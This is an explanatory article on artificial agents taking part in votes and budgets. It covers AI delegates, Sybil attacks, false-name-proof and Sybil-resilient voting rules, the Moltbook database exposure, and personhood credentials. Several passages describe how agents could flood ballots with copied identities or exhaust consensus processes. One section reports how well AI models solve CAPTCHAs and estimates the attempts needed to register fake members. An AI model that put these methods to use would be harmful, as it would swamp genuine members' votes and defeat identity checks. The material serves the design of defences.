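# Participation of artificial agents in collective decision mechanisms

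## What does it mean for an artificial agent to take part in a collective decision?

A collective decision mechanism is a procedure that turns the views of many participants into one outcome. Examples include elections, committee votes, consensus discussions and formulas for sharing out a common fund. Until recently, designers of these procedures could assume that the participants were people or organisations run by people. Artificial agents, software systems that pursue goals and act over several steps with little human direction, can now read a proposal, argue about it and submit a ballot. Whether they should depends partly on what "taking part" means, because the phrase covers several different arrangements.

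### One budget, four roles

Suppose a housing co-operative of 1,000 members has $100,000 to spend on shared projects this year. Members have proposed a playground, a drainage repair, a bicycle store and longer hours for the common room, but together these cost more than the fund holds. Many towns divide part of their public budget through a similar process, called participatory budgeting.

An agent can act as an adviser to a member who has no time to read the proposals. It reads them and tells her which ones suit her, and then she votes. P2P Foundation's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* describes work by Andy Hall's Free Systems project in which an AI system could learn a person's political philosophy and recommend a vote that matched their views. The formal procedure stays the same, with 1,000 members casting 1,000 ballots, but if 600 of them consult the same system, any slant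 in it can affect 600 ballots. The slant may be unintended, since the way a question is framed can change the answer. In an illustration from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a parent leans towards banning social media for under-15s if first asked about children's mental health online, but leans against a ban if first asked about the state's power over teenagers.

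Another member will be abroad during the vote, so he lets an agent vote for him. The agent is an AI delegate, and the member is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The operator is whoever runs the agent and can switch it off. That may be the member himself, but if the agent runs on a company's servers, the operator is the company, whose interests may differ from his. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website built on delegation. An agent there interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. On a schedule the user sets, it joins open discussions, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as common ground. The user can edit or withdraw the opinion afterwards. Low and colleagues argue that the agents have no perspective of their own and that their writing only conveys the user's.

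Artificial delegates appeal to designers mainly because some people don't vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) finds that when a group votes repeatedly with partial turnout, voters go more rounds in a row without getting anything they want. Adding delegates for the absentees typically restored the fairness measures to about their full-turnout levels. But the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges, about its own fellows' project, that learning what a person would prefer falls well short of having a mandate to act for that person.

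An agent can also join the discussion without having a vote. On the co-operative's forum, it might point out that the drainage estimate leaves out tax, or draft a compromise between the playground and the bicycle store. According to *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), most research on AI in group decisions has studied it in supporting roles like these, such as guide, facilitator or writer of consensus notes.

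This role carries risks even though it comes with no vote. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents spoke for invented people and divided a budget among four priorities. Nobody voted, and a separate agent drafted and revised the budget during the discussion, with its last draft taken as the decision. Agents moved that draft closer to what their principals wanted when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later.

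Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three ways of dividing such a budget. On average, participants rated their satisfaction 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when they sent an agent, and 6.1 when they told a single AI system their views and let it decide. But the people who spoke for themselves did so among four agents, so these scores do not compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans. When asked to make that comparison, participants split evenly.

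Finally, the co-operative could enrol an agent as a member in its own right, bringing the roll to 1,001 names. The agent would then have its own vote rather than exercising a principal's. *The Agent Economy* (2026) comes close to this idea by proposing agents that have digital identities independent of any human operator, hold their own wallets and build their own reputations. The paper is about markets, but some organisations give votes to whoever holds their assets, so an agent that could own those assets could also vote. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, likewise expect that some agents will act for individuals, others for groups and organisations, and others independently.

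### What each mechanism assumes about its participants

How much this matters depends on how the co-operative decides. A majority vote requires a list of members. The co-operative gives each member a ballot and funds the projects with the most support until the money runs out. The totals are meaningful only if each ballot comes from a different member and the list is finite.

A group can decide by consensus without a list of members. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has participants but no defined membership. Resnick (2014) points out in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that it would be nearly impossible to work out who should get a vote there. The chair of a working group therefore looks for unanswered objections, asking whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone is happy with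 it. If the group has honestly considered an objection and judged that other issues outweigh it, the chair can declare "rough consensus" even though the objector still disagrees. On this view, a group might lack rough consensus with a hundred people in favour and five against, and might have it with those numbers reversed.

Not counting votes only partly protects such a process from a crowd of agents, because every serious objection needs a considered reply and the people who reply have limited time. Resnick already warns about participants who think a proposal is deeply flawed but give up because they no longer have the energy to argue. He regards that as capitulation, not consensus. Agents do not tire, so a few hundred of them with plausible objections could wear out a working group without outvoting anyone.

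Token-weighted voting is the usual method in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote through a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Votes are proportional to the tokens a member holds, so splitting 100 tokens among ten accounts gains nothing. The method therefore works without checking whether accounts belong to different members, but it gives up equality between persons. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, cites research that found average participation of 6.3 per cent in DAO votes, with the top tenth of voters controlling 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Other work in the survey found that three to five voters could decide most votes in two large DAOs.

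The co-operative might instead use a funding formula such as the method of equal shares, which starts by dividing the fund equally among the members. Here, each member gets $100 to spend. A project goes ahead if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. A playground that costs $20,000 needs at least 200 supporters, so 200 parents can have it even if the other 800 members don't want it. This protects minorities better than a majority vote does, but it makes the size of everyone's share depend on an honest count of the members.

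Most of these procedures assume that participants are distinct from one another, few enough to count (or to hear out), and answerable for what they do. Designers seldom wrote these assumptions down because nothing threatened them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that works on public input into AI, argues that voting systems grew up around limited human attention, and that this basis fails once agents can act in parallel and without pause. The DAO figures suggest how quickly it could fail. If turnout in the co-operative were 6.3 per cent, 63 members would vote, and 64 agents that never missed a ballot would outnumber them. Answerability is also at risk, because an operator can delete an agent and start another under a new name, whereas neighbours can confront or expel a member who abuses the fund.

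### Four separate questions

Arguments about agents in collective decisions often fail to separate four questions: whether a participant is human, whether it is distinct from the other participants, who is accountable for it, and whether it is entitled to a say. The last question is about standing, the recognised status that entitles a participant to be heard or counted. Answering one question does not settle the others, as some possible ballots in the co-operative's vote show.

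| Source of the ballot | Human? | Distinct? | Who answers for it? | Entitled to a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member, voting once | Yes | Yes | The member | Yes |
| The same member, from a second account | Yes | No | The member, if anyone finds out | Not to a second vote |
| A neighbour who is not a member | Yes | Yes | The neighbour | No |
| The registered delegate of an absent member | No | Yes, if each member may send only one | The member, and perhaps the operator | Only through the member's right |
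| One of 300 agents that a building firm runs | No | Doubtful | The firm | No |
| An agent with no known operator | No | Unknown | Nobody | Not under the present rules |

The simplest case is the neighbour, who has no vote because he does not belong to the co-operative, even though he is human, separate from everyone else and easy to find if he misbehaves. Standing comes from the group's rules. The first three answers leave open whether an agent could ever have a moral claim on those rules.

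Distinctness is the hardest of the four to define for software. People have separate bodies, but two agents may share an underlying model, a set of instructions or an operator, and it is not obvious which of these should make them count as one. Even delegates with different principals can be less separate than they look. Low and colleagues report that in one discussion on Habermolt, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview opened with the same phrase, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on their users. The 54 opinions may therefore represent rather fewer independent views.

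Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, ask on whose behalf an agent acts, who authorised it, what they authorised and for how long, and whether they can withdraw permission. They argue that an agent's ability to operate by itself gives it no moral or legal agency, and that the people and organisations behind it remain responsible. But identifying a person behind an agent does not settle whose views it expresses or who is liable for what it does. Every agent on Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch, has a human owner, yet the Cooperative AI Foundation observes that nothing ties an agent's posts to its owner's views. If an agent in a DAO votes for a faulty software upgrade and members lose money, Xia and colleagues find no current framework that assigns the blame among the model's developer, the operator and the organisation.

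Some tools can be used to answer two of the questions at once, which may be why people confuse the questions. Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to one human who has no other account in the same system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever controls an agent could have to present such proof before the agent receives certain allocations, such as a basic income in a community currency. The proof would establish that one human is behind the account, but not that this human wrote the comment or chose the ballot.

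Some rules can work only if several of these questions are answered first. If the co-operative let agents vote but capped their combined share at 10 per cent, the organisers would need to know which voters are agents, and also that an apparent human voter is not an eleventh account of the same operator. Xia and colleagues likewise conclude that limiting the voting power of AI systems in DAOs requires a reliable way to tell them from humans, which in turn requires ensuring that nobody can hold more than one identity. No current blockchain standard guarantees this.

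### Sybil attacks and the tyranny of the majority

Two fears dominate discussion of agents as voters. Both involve large numbers, and they are easy to mix up.

A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain extra influence by posing as many separate participants. The term comes from computer networks, where Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* used it for forging multiple identities. The paper distinguishes an entity, which exists and acts, from an identity, which is how an entity presents itself to others. A computer dealing with strangers over a network can observe only identities, so what look like ten independent machines may be one. In the co-operative, one resident who wants the $20,000 playground could register 250 invented members. The formula would then divide the fund by 1,250 instead of 1,000, reducing each share to $80 and giving the invented members exactly $20,000 in total.

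Tyranny of the majority occurs when a majority uses its numbers to override the basic interests of a minority. Suppose that 600 members live on high ground and 400 live on low ground that floods. Every year the 600 vote to spend the whole fund on their own side, and the drains on the low ground stay broken. All 600 are real, separate, accountable and entitled to vote, and none of them is deceiving anyone.

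Better identification can expose the 250 invented members, but it would only confirm that the 600 are who they claim to be, so the decision rule itself has to protect the people with flooded cellars. The rule could guarantee each group a minimum, use a formula such as equal shares, or follow a process like the IETF's, in which a large majority cannot simply dismiss an objection.

Agents could bring about either situation. If one operator runs 5,000 copies and presents them as 5,000 voters, that is a Sybil attack. If the co-operative instead admitted 5,000 agents as members, each with its own goals and operator, no identity would be false, but the 1,000 human members would become a permanent minority in their own housing. A human majority could also override agents that had a legitimate interest at stake. The two situations are harder to tell apart with agents than with people, because agents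 can be copied and a group must first decide when two copies count as two voters.

### From thought experiment to practice

Proposals for software that votes on a citizen's behalf predate current AI systems, but in 2025 and 2026 people built such systems and put some of them online. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 proposals from major blockchain projects, in a simulation with nothing at stake, and found that its choices aligned strongly with the human results. The company Event Horizon deployed more than 200 voting agents in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), where they handled over $204 million in votes, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a retrospective on a personal website. The retrospective also lists Event Horizon among several DAO governance ventures that failed or faltered between September 2025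 and March 2026. Live voting by agents is therefore feasible, but this case gives little evidence that it can be sustained.

Habermolt is smaller and open to the public. Low and colleagues counted 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions on it by late May 2026. Meta, which has a far larger potential audience, had launched an autonomous personal agent called Muse by 9 September 2026, according to a photo caption in Komaitis and Chowdhury's article. A general-purpose agent like this raises the questions above even without a special voting platform. If it can fill in web forms and write comments for its user, it can do so on a co-operative's budget page, whether or not the co-operative has a rule about agents.

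## Why does counting votes fail when identities can be copied?

Invented members can reverse a majority vote as well as drain a common fund. Suppose a building firm offers to buy the housing co-operative's garden, and the members vote 600 to 400 to keep it. If one of the 400 had registered 201 invented members beforehand, the sale would have passed by 601 votes to 600. The attacker needs one more false identity than the margin of defeat, however large the group is. In a town of a million voters split 501,000 to 499,000, the attacker would need 2,001.

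Some organisers have run polls with almost no defence against duplicate identities. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a worldwide election of the "New Seven Wonders of the World", in which anyone with an email address could vote online. The organisers also sold extra votes, but people could get one much more cheaply by opening another email account.

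The natural remedy is to check that every ballot comes from a different voter. In 2002, Douceur showed how hard this is for a group without a central register.

### Telling strangers apart by their messages

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. These networks use redundancy to guard against computers that fail or cheat. If five computers hold copies of a file, losing one copy doesn't destroy the file. But if the five are really one computer under five names, that computer can lose or destroy every copy.

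In Douceur's model, every entity connects to a shared communication network, where every message reaches everyone within a fixed time and nobody can block or delay it. "Correct" entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while "faulty" entities can do whatever their resources allow, including presenting several identities. An identity can be as simple as a cryptographic key. The network is deliberately more favorable to correct entities than a real one, so if they can't keep out false identities here, they are unlikely to do better in practice.

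An entity can learn about others from a trusted agency, its own tests, or what other entities tell it. Douceur considers the case without a trusted agency and asks how much an entity can learn from the other two sources.

Two entities can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, the group can send each identity its own mathematical puzzle, which takes a lot of guessing to solve but only a moment to check. A machine that presents ten identities must then solve ten puzzles before the deadline. Because this tests computing power, an attacker with 300 times the resources of the weakest machine the group wants to admit can pass as 300 machines. The group must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, free up its hardware and start on the next, and so present any number of identities.

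The group could instead admit any newcomer for whom enough existing members vouch, say ten. Ten colluding attackers who get in honestly can then vouch for as many invented members as they like, and fewer can do the same if they have the resources to pose as ten. Even one attacker with a single weak machine can exploit the system if members carry out their tests at different times. The attacker divides 1,000 honest members into 100 groups of ten and presents a new identity to each group in turn, so ten honest members vouch for each of the 100 identities.

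Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are possible unless three conditions all hold. All entities must have nearly equal resources, they must validate all identities simultaneously across the system, and the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of faulty entities. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large distributed system.

The result applies only to systems without a central authority. The co-operative has such an authority if its secretary meets every new resident and keeps the list. Douceur points out that many systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a network that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on the body that oversees how those addresses are handed out. He also notes that methods of establishing people's identities online generally depend on some direct interaction in the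 physical world.

Agents are more like Douceur's machines than like the residents, because nobody can meet one in person and an operator can start another for the price of the computing. How much this matters depends on the setting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents governed by a single organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in "open environments" with no central governing authority. Douceur's result applies most directly to open environments. The condition of equal resources looks even less plausible there, since one operator may have a laptop and another a data centre.

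### What an extra identity is worth

How much an attacker gains from false identities depends on the counting rule, and some rules designed to be fairer than a simple majority are among the easiest to exploit.

Under quadratic voting, participants buy votes with credits, and *v* votes on an issue cost *v*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten cost 100. People who care strongly about an issue can buy more votes on it, but each additional vote costs more than the last, so dominating the outcome is expensive. A member who puts 100 credits into the garden vote gets 10 votes. If she spreads the same credits over 100 accounts, each account buys one vote for 1 credit, and she gets 100 votes. If the organisers give every new account its own 100 credits, each account can buy 10 votes, and she gets 1,000.

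Quadratic funding applies a similar idea to gifts. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, and a common fund pays the difference between that amount and what the donors gave. One gift of $100 yields (√100)² = $100, so the fund adds nothing. A hundred gifts of $1 yield (100 × √1)² = $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. The formula favours many donors by design, because a hundred donors are better evidence of public benefit than one rich donor. But one donor who splits $100 across 100 accounts gets the project the same $10,000, and if he also runs the project, that total includes his own $100. With 317 accounts and a dollar in each, he could claim a subsidy of $100,172, more than the co-operative's whole fund. The organisers would have to scale the claims down, so honest projects would lose money.

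| Counting rule | Result from one account | Result from the same resources in 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 1 vote | 100 votes |
| Quadratic voting, 100 credits in total | 10 votes | 100 votes |
| Quadratic funding, $100 in total | $100 for the project | $10,000 for the project |
| Token-weighted voting, 100 tokens in total | 100 votes | 100 votes |

Splitting funds across accounts gives an advantage under the quadratic rules because the first credit or dollar in an account counts for more than the hundredth. Using *k* accounts multiplies the votes that a fixed budget buys by √*k* and the payout from a fixed gift by *k*. Token-weighted voting avoids this by counting tokens instead of accounts. Influence then grows with resources by design, as an attacker's influence does in Douceur's puzzle tests.

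If each token carries one vote, a person with 501 tokens outvotes 499 people with one each. Limiting the power of large holders is hard without again rewarding people for creating extra identities. If the organisation caps each account at 50 votes, the large holder can divide her tokens among 11 accounts and keep all 501 votes. Giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens would also reward her for splitting them up.

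### Voting rules that ignore extra votes

Partial identity checks do not make equal voting secure. Conitzer and Yokoo observe that limiting accounts per internet address, for example, may stop someone from getting thousands of identities. That may be enough to stop spam, but a voter can still benefit from a few false names. They therefore discuss accepting that people may vote more than once and looking for a rule that gives them no reason to.

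Researchers call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting more than one vote. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2008) worked out exactly which rules, including those that use chance, have this property, never leave anyone worse off for voting, and treat all options alike.

For two options, the best such rule is that an option wins if every ballot is for it, and otherwise the organisers toss a fair coin.

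A member who wants to sell the garden gains nothing by inventing another member. If all the other voters want to keep it, her one vote forces a coin toss, and a second vote would not change that. If the others are divided, a coin toss decides the outcome however she votes. If they all want to sell, she wins anyway.

However, the rule hardly responds to voters' preferences. As Conitzer and Yokoo point out, if 100 people prefer one option and a single person prefers the other, each option has a 50 per cent chance. In the co-operative, one resident who disagreed with 999 neighbours could cause the decision to be made by a coin toss.

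A short argument shows why no false-name-proof rule can do better. Suppose one member wants to keep the garden and one wants to sell it. A rule that treats both options alike must give each a 50 per cent chance. If a second vote to keep the garden raised the chance of keeping it, the lone supporter could cast that vote herself under a false name, so the rule cannot allow an increase. It cannot allow a decrease either, because then a real second supporter would do better not to vote. The chance therefore stays at 50 per cent, and the same reasoning applies to every further vote to keep the garden. Because ballots cast under false names look the same as real ones, the rule has to ignore additional real supporters too.

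The results are worse with more than two options. The best rule draws two options at random, regardless of the ballots, and applies the unanimity test to that pair. If all 1,000 members ranked the drainage repair first among four projects, it would have only a 50 per cent chance of winning, because it would be left out of the pair half of the time.

The argument assumes that extra votes cost nothing. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) considers the case where each extra vote has a small cost *c*, such as the effort of opening another account, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have some support, the best rule gives the leading option a winning chance of 1/2 + *c* × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises a voter's chance of winning by at most *c*, which is worth no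 more than the vote costs, so the voter doesn't profit from casting it.

This restores something close to majority rule. If *c* is 0.01, a lead of 50 votes guarantees victory, so the 600 members who want to keep the garden are certain to win. As a group grows, close results become less likely, and Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of choosing the majority's option approaches 1.

But *c* depends on how much the voter stands to gain. If the building firm expects to make $100,000 from the garden and a false account costs $10, *c* is 0.0001. A rule that deters the firm would give the 600 members a 52 per cent chance, barely better than the coin.

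The rule also fails if voters share the cost. Four hundred people who want to sell could split the cost *c* of each false account and each pay very little. Wagman and Conitzer derive the best rule that withstands such groups. Under it, when an option has *k* supporters, one more vote can add no more than *c*/*k* to its chance of winning. Even with *c* at 0.1, which is high, a 600 to 400 majority would win only about 54 per cent of the time. They calculate that, at this cost, the rule chooses against the majority at least 40 per cent of the time in very large groups, provided that the probability of a voter favouring either option is between one third and two thirds. Costs therefore help mainly when attackers act alone and have little at stake, and a firm bidding for a garden does not fit that description well.

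### Making change harder than no change

Conitzer's result depends on treating both options alike. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, drop this requirement. They make the status quo an option in every vote and let it win unless support for change is strong enough. They also assume that some false identities will always get through and that the group can estimate how many.

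"Sybil safety" means that false identities cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters. A group could achieve this by never changing anything, so a second condition, "Sybil liveness", requires that the genuine voters can change the status quo even if every false identity opposes them.

Let σ be the share of voters that are false identities. For a yes-or-no proposal to pass, Shahaf and colleagues require more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the votes. This threshold comes from the worst case, in which every false identity votes for the proposal. Those votes are σ of the total, and the votes of half the genuine voters are (1 − σ)/2. These add up to 1/2 + σ/2, so a proposal that gets more than this must have the support of most genuine voters.

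Suppose the co-operative has 1,000 genuine members and 250 invented ones. The share of false identities is 250/1,250, or 20 per cent, and the threshold is 60 per cent, so a proposal needs at least 751 votes. The 400 members who want to sell the garden and the 250 invented members have 650 votes between them, which is enough for a simple majority but too few to meet this threshold, so the proposal to sell fails. If all 250 invented members support a proposal, it needs 501 genuine votes to pass.

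The drawback appears when the false identities vote against a change that most members want. All 751 votes must then come from the 1,000 genuine members, so the proposal needs the support of just over 75 per cent of them. In general, the required share of genuine voters exceeds one half by σ/(1 − σ).

| False identities as a share of all voters (σ) | Votes needed for a change, more than | Genuine support needed if all false identities oppose it, more than |
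|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100%, so no change is possible |

Shahaf and colleagues consider the trade-off "quite reasonable" when fewer than 10 per cent of voters are false. When at least a third are false, they still cannot force a change, but they can block one that every genuine member supports.

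This burden falls more heavily on people whom the status quo serves badly. Suppose the 400 members with flooded cellars propose to repair their drains. Under a simple majority with no false identities, they need 101 votes from their 600 neighbours on high ground. With 250 invented members voting against them under the new rule, they need 351. A defence against Sybil attacks can therefore make it harder for a neglected minority to get help. The approach also suits some decisions better than others, because it depends on a clear status quo. The status quo is clear for the garden, but less clear when the co-operative has to divide up a new fund, unless spending nothing counts as the default.

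Shahaf and colleagues extend the method to votes among several options. An option must beat the status quo and every other surviving option by the higher threshold, or the status quo remains. They also cover votes on a number, such as a monthly service charge. The group normally takes the median, the middle value when the votes are in order, but extreme votes by false identities can shift it. To counter this, the group discards as many votes as there may be false identities, from the end towards which it wants to move.

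Suppose the charge is now $50 and eleven votes come in, at $45, $50, $52, $54, $55, $58, $60, $62, $70, $500 and $500. The median is $58. If the group believes that two of the eleven voters may be false, it drops the two highest votes and raises the charge to the median of the rest, $55. If the new median had been $50 or less, the charge would not have changed. For quadratic voting, Shahaf and colleagues only suggest, as future work, suppressing the most influential voters in a similar way.

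All of these thresholds depend on an estimate of σ, and safety is not guaranteed if that estimate is too low. Shahaf and colleagues propose drawing a random sample of voters, checking whether each is genuine (by looking at her Facebook profile, for example) and adding a margin for error. This method seems weaker now that an agent can write a plausible profile and keep it active.

### When genuine voters stay at home

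Shahaf and colleagues also assume that every genuine member votes. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, call this a major limitation. They cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible voters took part. Even when few genuine members vote, every false identity may do so in the worst case.

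An attacker needs far fewer false identities when turnout is low. If all 1,000 members of the co-operative vote, the attacker needs 500 false identities to reach one third of the ballots and block every change. At 7.5 per cent turnout, only 75 members vote, and 38 false identities are enough.

Safety also suffers, because the few genuine people who vote may not represent the rest. Meir and colleagues give an example in which three genuine voters prefer the status quo and two false ones want a change. If two of the genuine voters stay at home, the change wins 2 to 1. Meir and colleagues propose adding "virtual votes" for the status quo, in proportion to the number of ballots cast. In this example, two virtual votes would make the status quo win 3 to 2.

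Virtual votes also make it harder for genuine voters to change anything. Meir and colleagues prove that no other mechanism offers a better trade-off between safety and liveness if any combination of genuine voters may be absent. The trade-off improves if the people who vote are a random sample, and much more if each absent voter's vote then goes to the active voter with the nearest views. AI delegates might also vote for absent members, but only if each delegate represents a different, real member, because otherwise they would add to the false identities they are supposed to outweigh.

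### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Accounts can far outnumber the people behind them, as they did on Moltbook, a social network where agents can post, comment and vote. In January 2026, the cloud security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change the platform's database. According to Wiz's own report, *Hacking Moltbook*, the platform claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a simple program could have added millions more.

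These figures are good evidence that an account on an open platform can cost almost nothing. They also show that the number of registered agents is a poor measure of the number of independent participants. If each owner were entitled to one vote and every agent cast one, nearly 99 per cent of the votes would be surplus, whereas the method of Shahaf and colleagues fails at 33 per cent.

But the figures do not show that anyone carried out a Sybil attack. Wiz did not report that an owner had used extra agents to swing a vote, and many of the registered agents may never have done anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* interprets the numbers as a sign of "heavy centralization". That is fair as a comparison of agents with owners, but it does not tell us how the agents were distributed. An average of 88 agents per owner could mean that every owner had 88 or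 that one owner had a million. Even the 17,000 owners may not all be distinct people, since one person could have opened several accounts.

Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, as concluding that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The counts support the part about fleets, but they are weaker evidence of how closely the humans directed their agents, and they don't show whether any agent might deserve a vote of its own. Wiz also found that people could post as agents, because Moltbook had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system. The 1.5 million accounts are therefore not a reliable count of agents either.

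When identities are this easy to copy, a group that wants equal votes has to exclude duplicates before the vote, for example by requiring a credential that each person can obtain only once.

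## How can people prove that each of them is one person?

Websites have long kept out automated programs by setting visitors a small task that is easy for people but hard for software. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, in which a visitor copies distorted letters, picks out pictures or drags a puzzle piece into place. It works only as long as people can do something that software cannot.

That gap has narrowed quickly. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that people solved 93.3 per cent of a varied set of modern puzzles, while every agent it tested fell far short. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 per cent on average, and four of the eight copied distorted text without mistakes. The two tests used different puzzles, so the figures give only a rough idea of a year's progress.

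Agents did much worse when Song and colleagues also checked how the agents had reached the answer, for example whether they had dragged a piece in one continuous movement. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88 per cent to 23.8 per cent, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed 45 per cent. Song and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet reliably stand in for people on protected websites. But an unreliable agent is enough for someone who wants false accounts, unless the website limits retries. At a success rate of 23.8 per cent, an agent needs about four attempts per account, so registering 250 invented members of the housing co-operative would take roughly 1,050 attempts.

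An attacker can also pay people to solve the puzzles. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, note that automated scripts already send CAPTCHAs to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. Website owners could make the puzzles harder, but then more people would fail them.

A more basic problem for voting is that one person can solve 250 CAPTCHAs in a row and open 250 accounts, even if no machine could solve the puzzles. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* likewise distinguishes being human from being a *unique* human. Designers have therefore turned from testing what visitors can do to establishing that each account belongs to a different person. Adler and colleagues base their proposal on two things AI systems cannot do: pass as a person in the physical world and break modern cryptography.

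### From enrolment to ballot

The proposed solution is the personhood credential, a digital token that proves its holder is a unique human without revealing which one. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. The issuer can be a government, a company or a small local body. In the co-operative, it could be the secretary.

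A member enrols by visiting the secretary, who can see that she is a person. Enrolment needs some step in the physical world, because otherwise an agent could enrol. A passport could replace the visit, since somebody once had to obtain it in person.

The secretary then checks that her name isn't already on the list of members who have a credential. Adler and colleagues want the issuer to keep as little information as possible for this check, and here a list of names is enough.

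The next step is to issue the credential. Adler and colleagues leave the technical design open, but in one common arrangement the member's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key is a long random number that never leaves the phone. The secretary adds the public key to a published list, which will eventually have 1,000 entries.

When she votes, her phone has to show the budget website that it holds a secret key matching one of the 1,000 entries, without revealing which. It does this mathematically, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In the classic illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that their colours differ without telling him which ball is red. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and his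 friend tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly every time would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is practically certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

The website must also recognise a second ballot from the same member. Her phone therefore combines the secret key with the name of the vote in a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse. The resulting string of characters is her pseudonym for this vote. If she votes again, the same key and name produce the same pseudonym, and the website rejects the ballot. She can't make up a different pseudonym, because the proof also shows that she calculated hers from a key on the list.

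On the residents' forum, the same key produces an unrelated pseudonym. The forum can also limit her to one account, but neither website can tell that she uses the other. Worldcoin, whose white paper describes a similar system, points out that this hides each person among everyone who has enrolled. The co-operative's members would be hidden among 1,000 people, but the first five to enrol would have little privacy until others joined. The credential also doesn't prevent other kinds of tracking, such as recognising someone's browser.

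Members lose phones, so the secretary needs a way to cancel a credential and issue another. Adler and colleagues warn that if replacement is too easy, the limit of one credential per person weakens. A member could vote, report her phone lost and vote again with the new credential, unless the secretary bars replacements from any vote already under way.

Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of several issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful. But each issuer can check only its own list, so a person could hold one credential from each. That does little harm on a social network, where the aim is to stop one person from running thousands of accounts, but it matters in a vote. If the co-operative accepted credentials from three issuers and 125 members signed up with all three, those members could cast 250 extra votes.

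A credential from an outside issuer also doesn't show that its holder belongs to the co-operative, because the neighbour who isn't a member would have one too. Only members can get a credential from the secretary, so it also proves membership, but an organisation that relies on a global issuer needs a separate proof.

Researchers are still working on the mathematics of proving that each participant is one person. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents its work as the start of a rigorous foundation for such proofs. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes a blockchain registry for voting and other uses that allow only one account per person. The registry relies on an issuer to vouch for each user's credential, but the issuer cannot use cryptography to determine whether an applicant has already enrolled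 under another name.

### How an issuer can check for duplicates

The secretary can do this for 1,000 neighbours. An issuer dealing with millions of strangers needs something else to check against.

| Basis of the check | What it shows | Whom it leaves out | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | A state has a record of this person | People without papers, or whose state refuses them | The state, and whoever inspects the documents |
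| Iris scan | These eyes have not enrolled before | People with no scanner nearby, and those who cannot or will not use one | The maker and operators of the scanner |
| Vouching | Existing members believe this is a separate person | Newcomers who know no members | The members who vouch |
| Gathering at a fixed time | This person was in one place at that moment | People who cannot travel or are busy at that hour | The organisers at every site |

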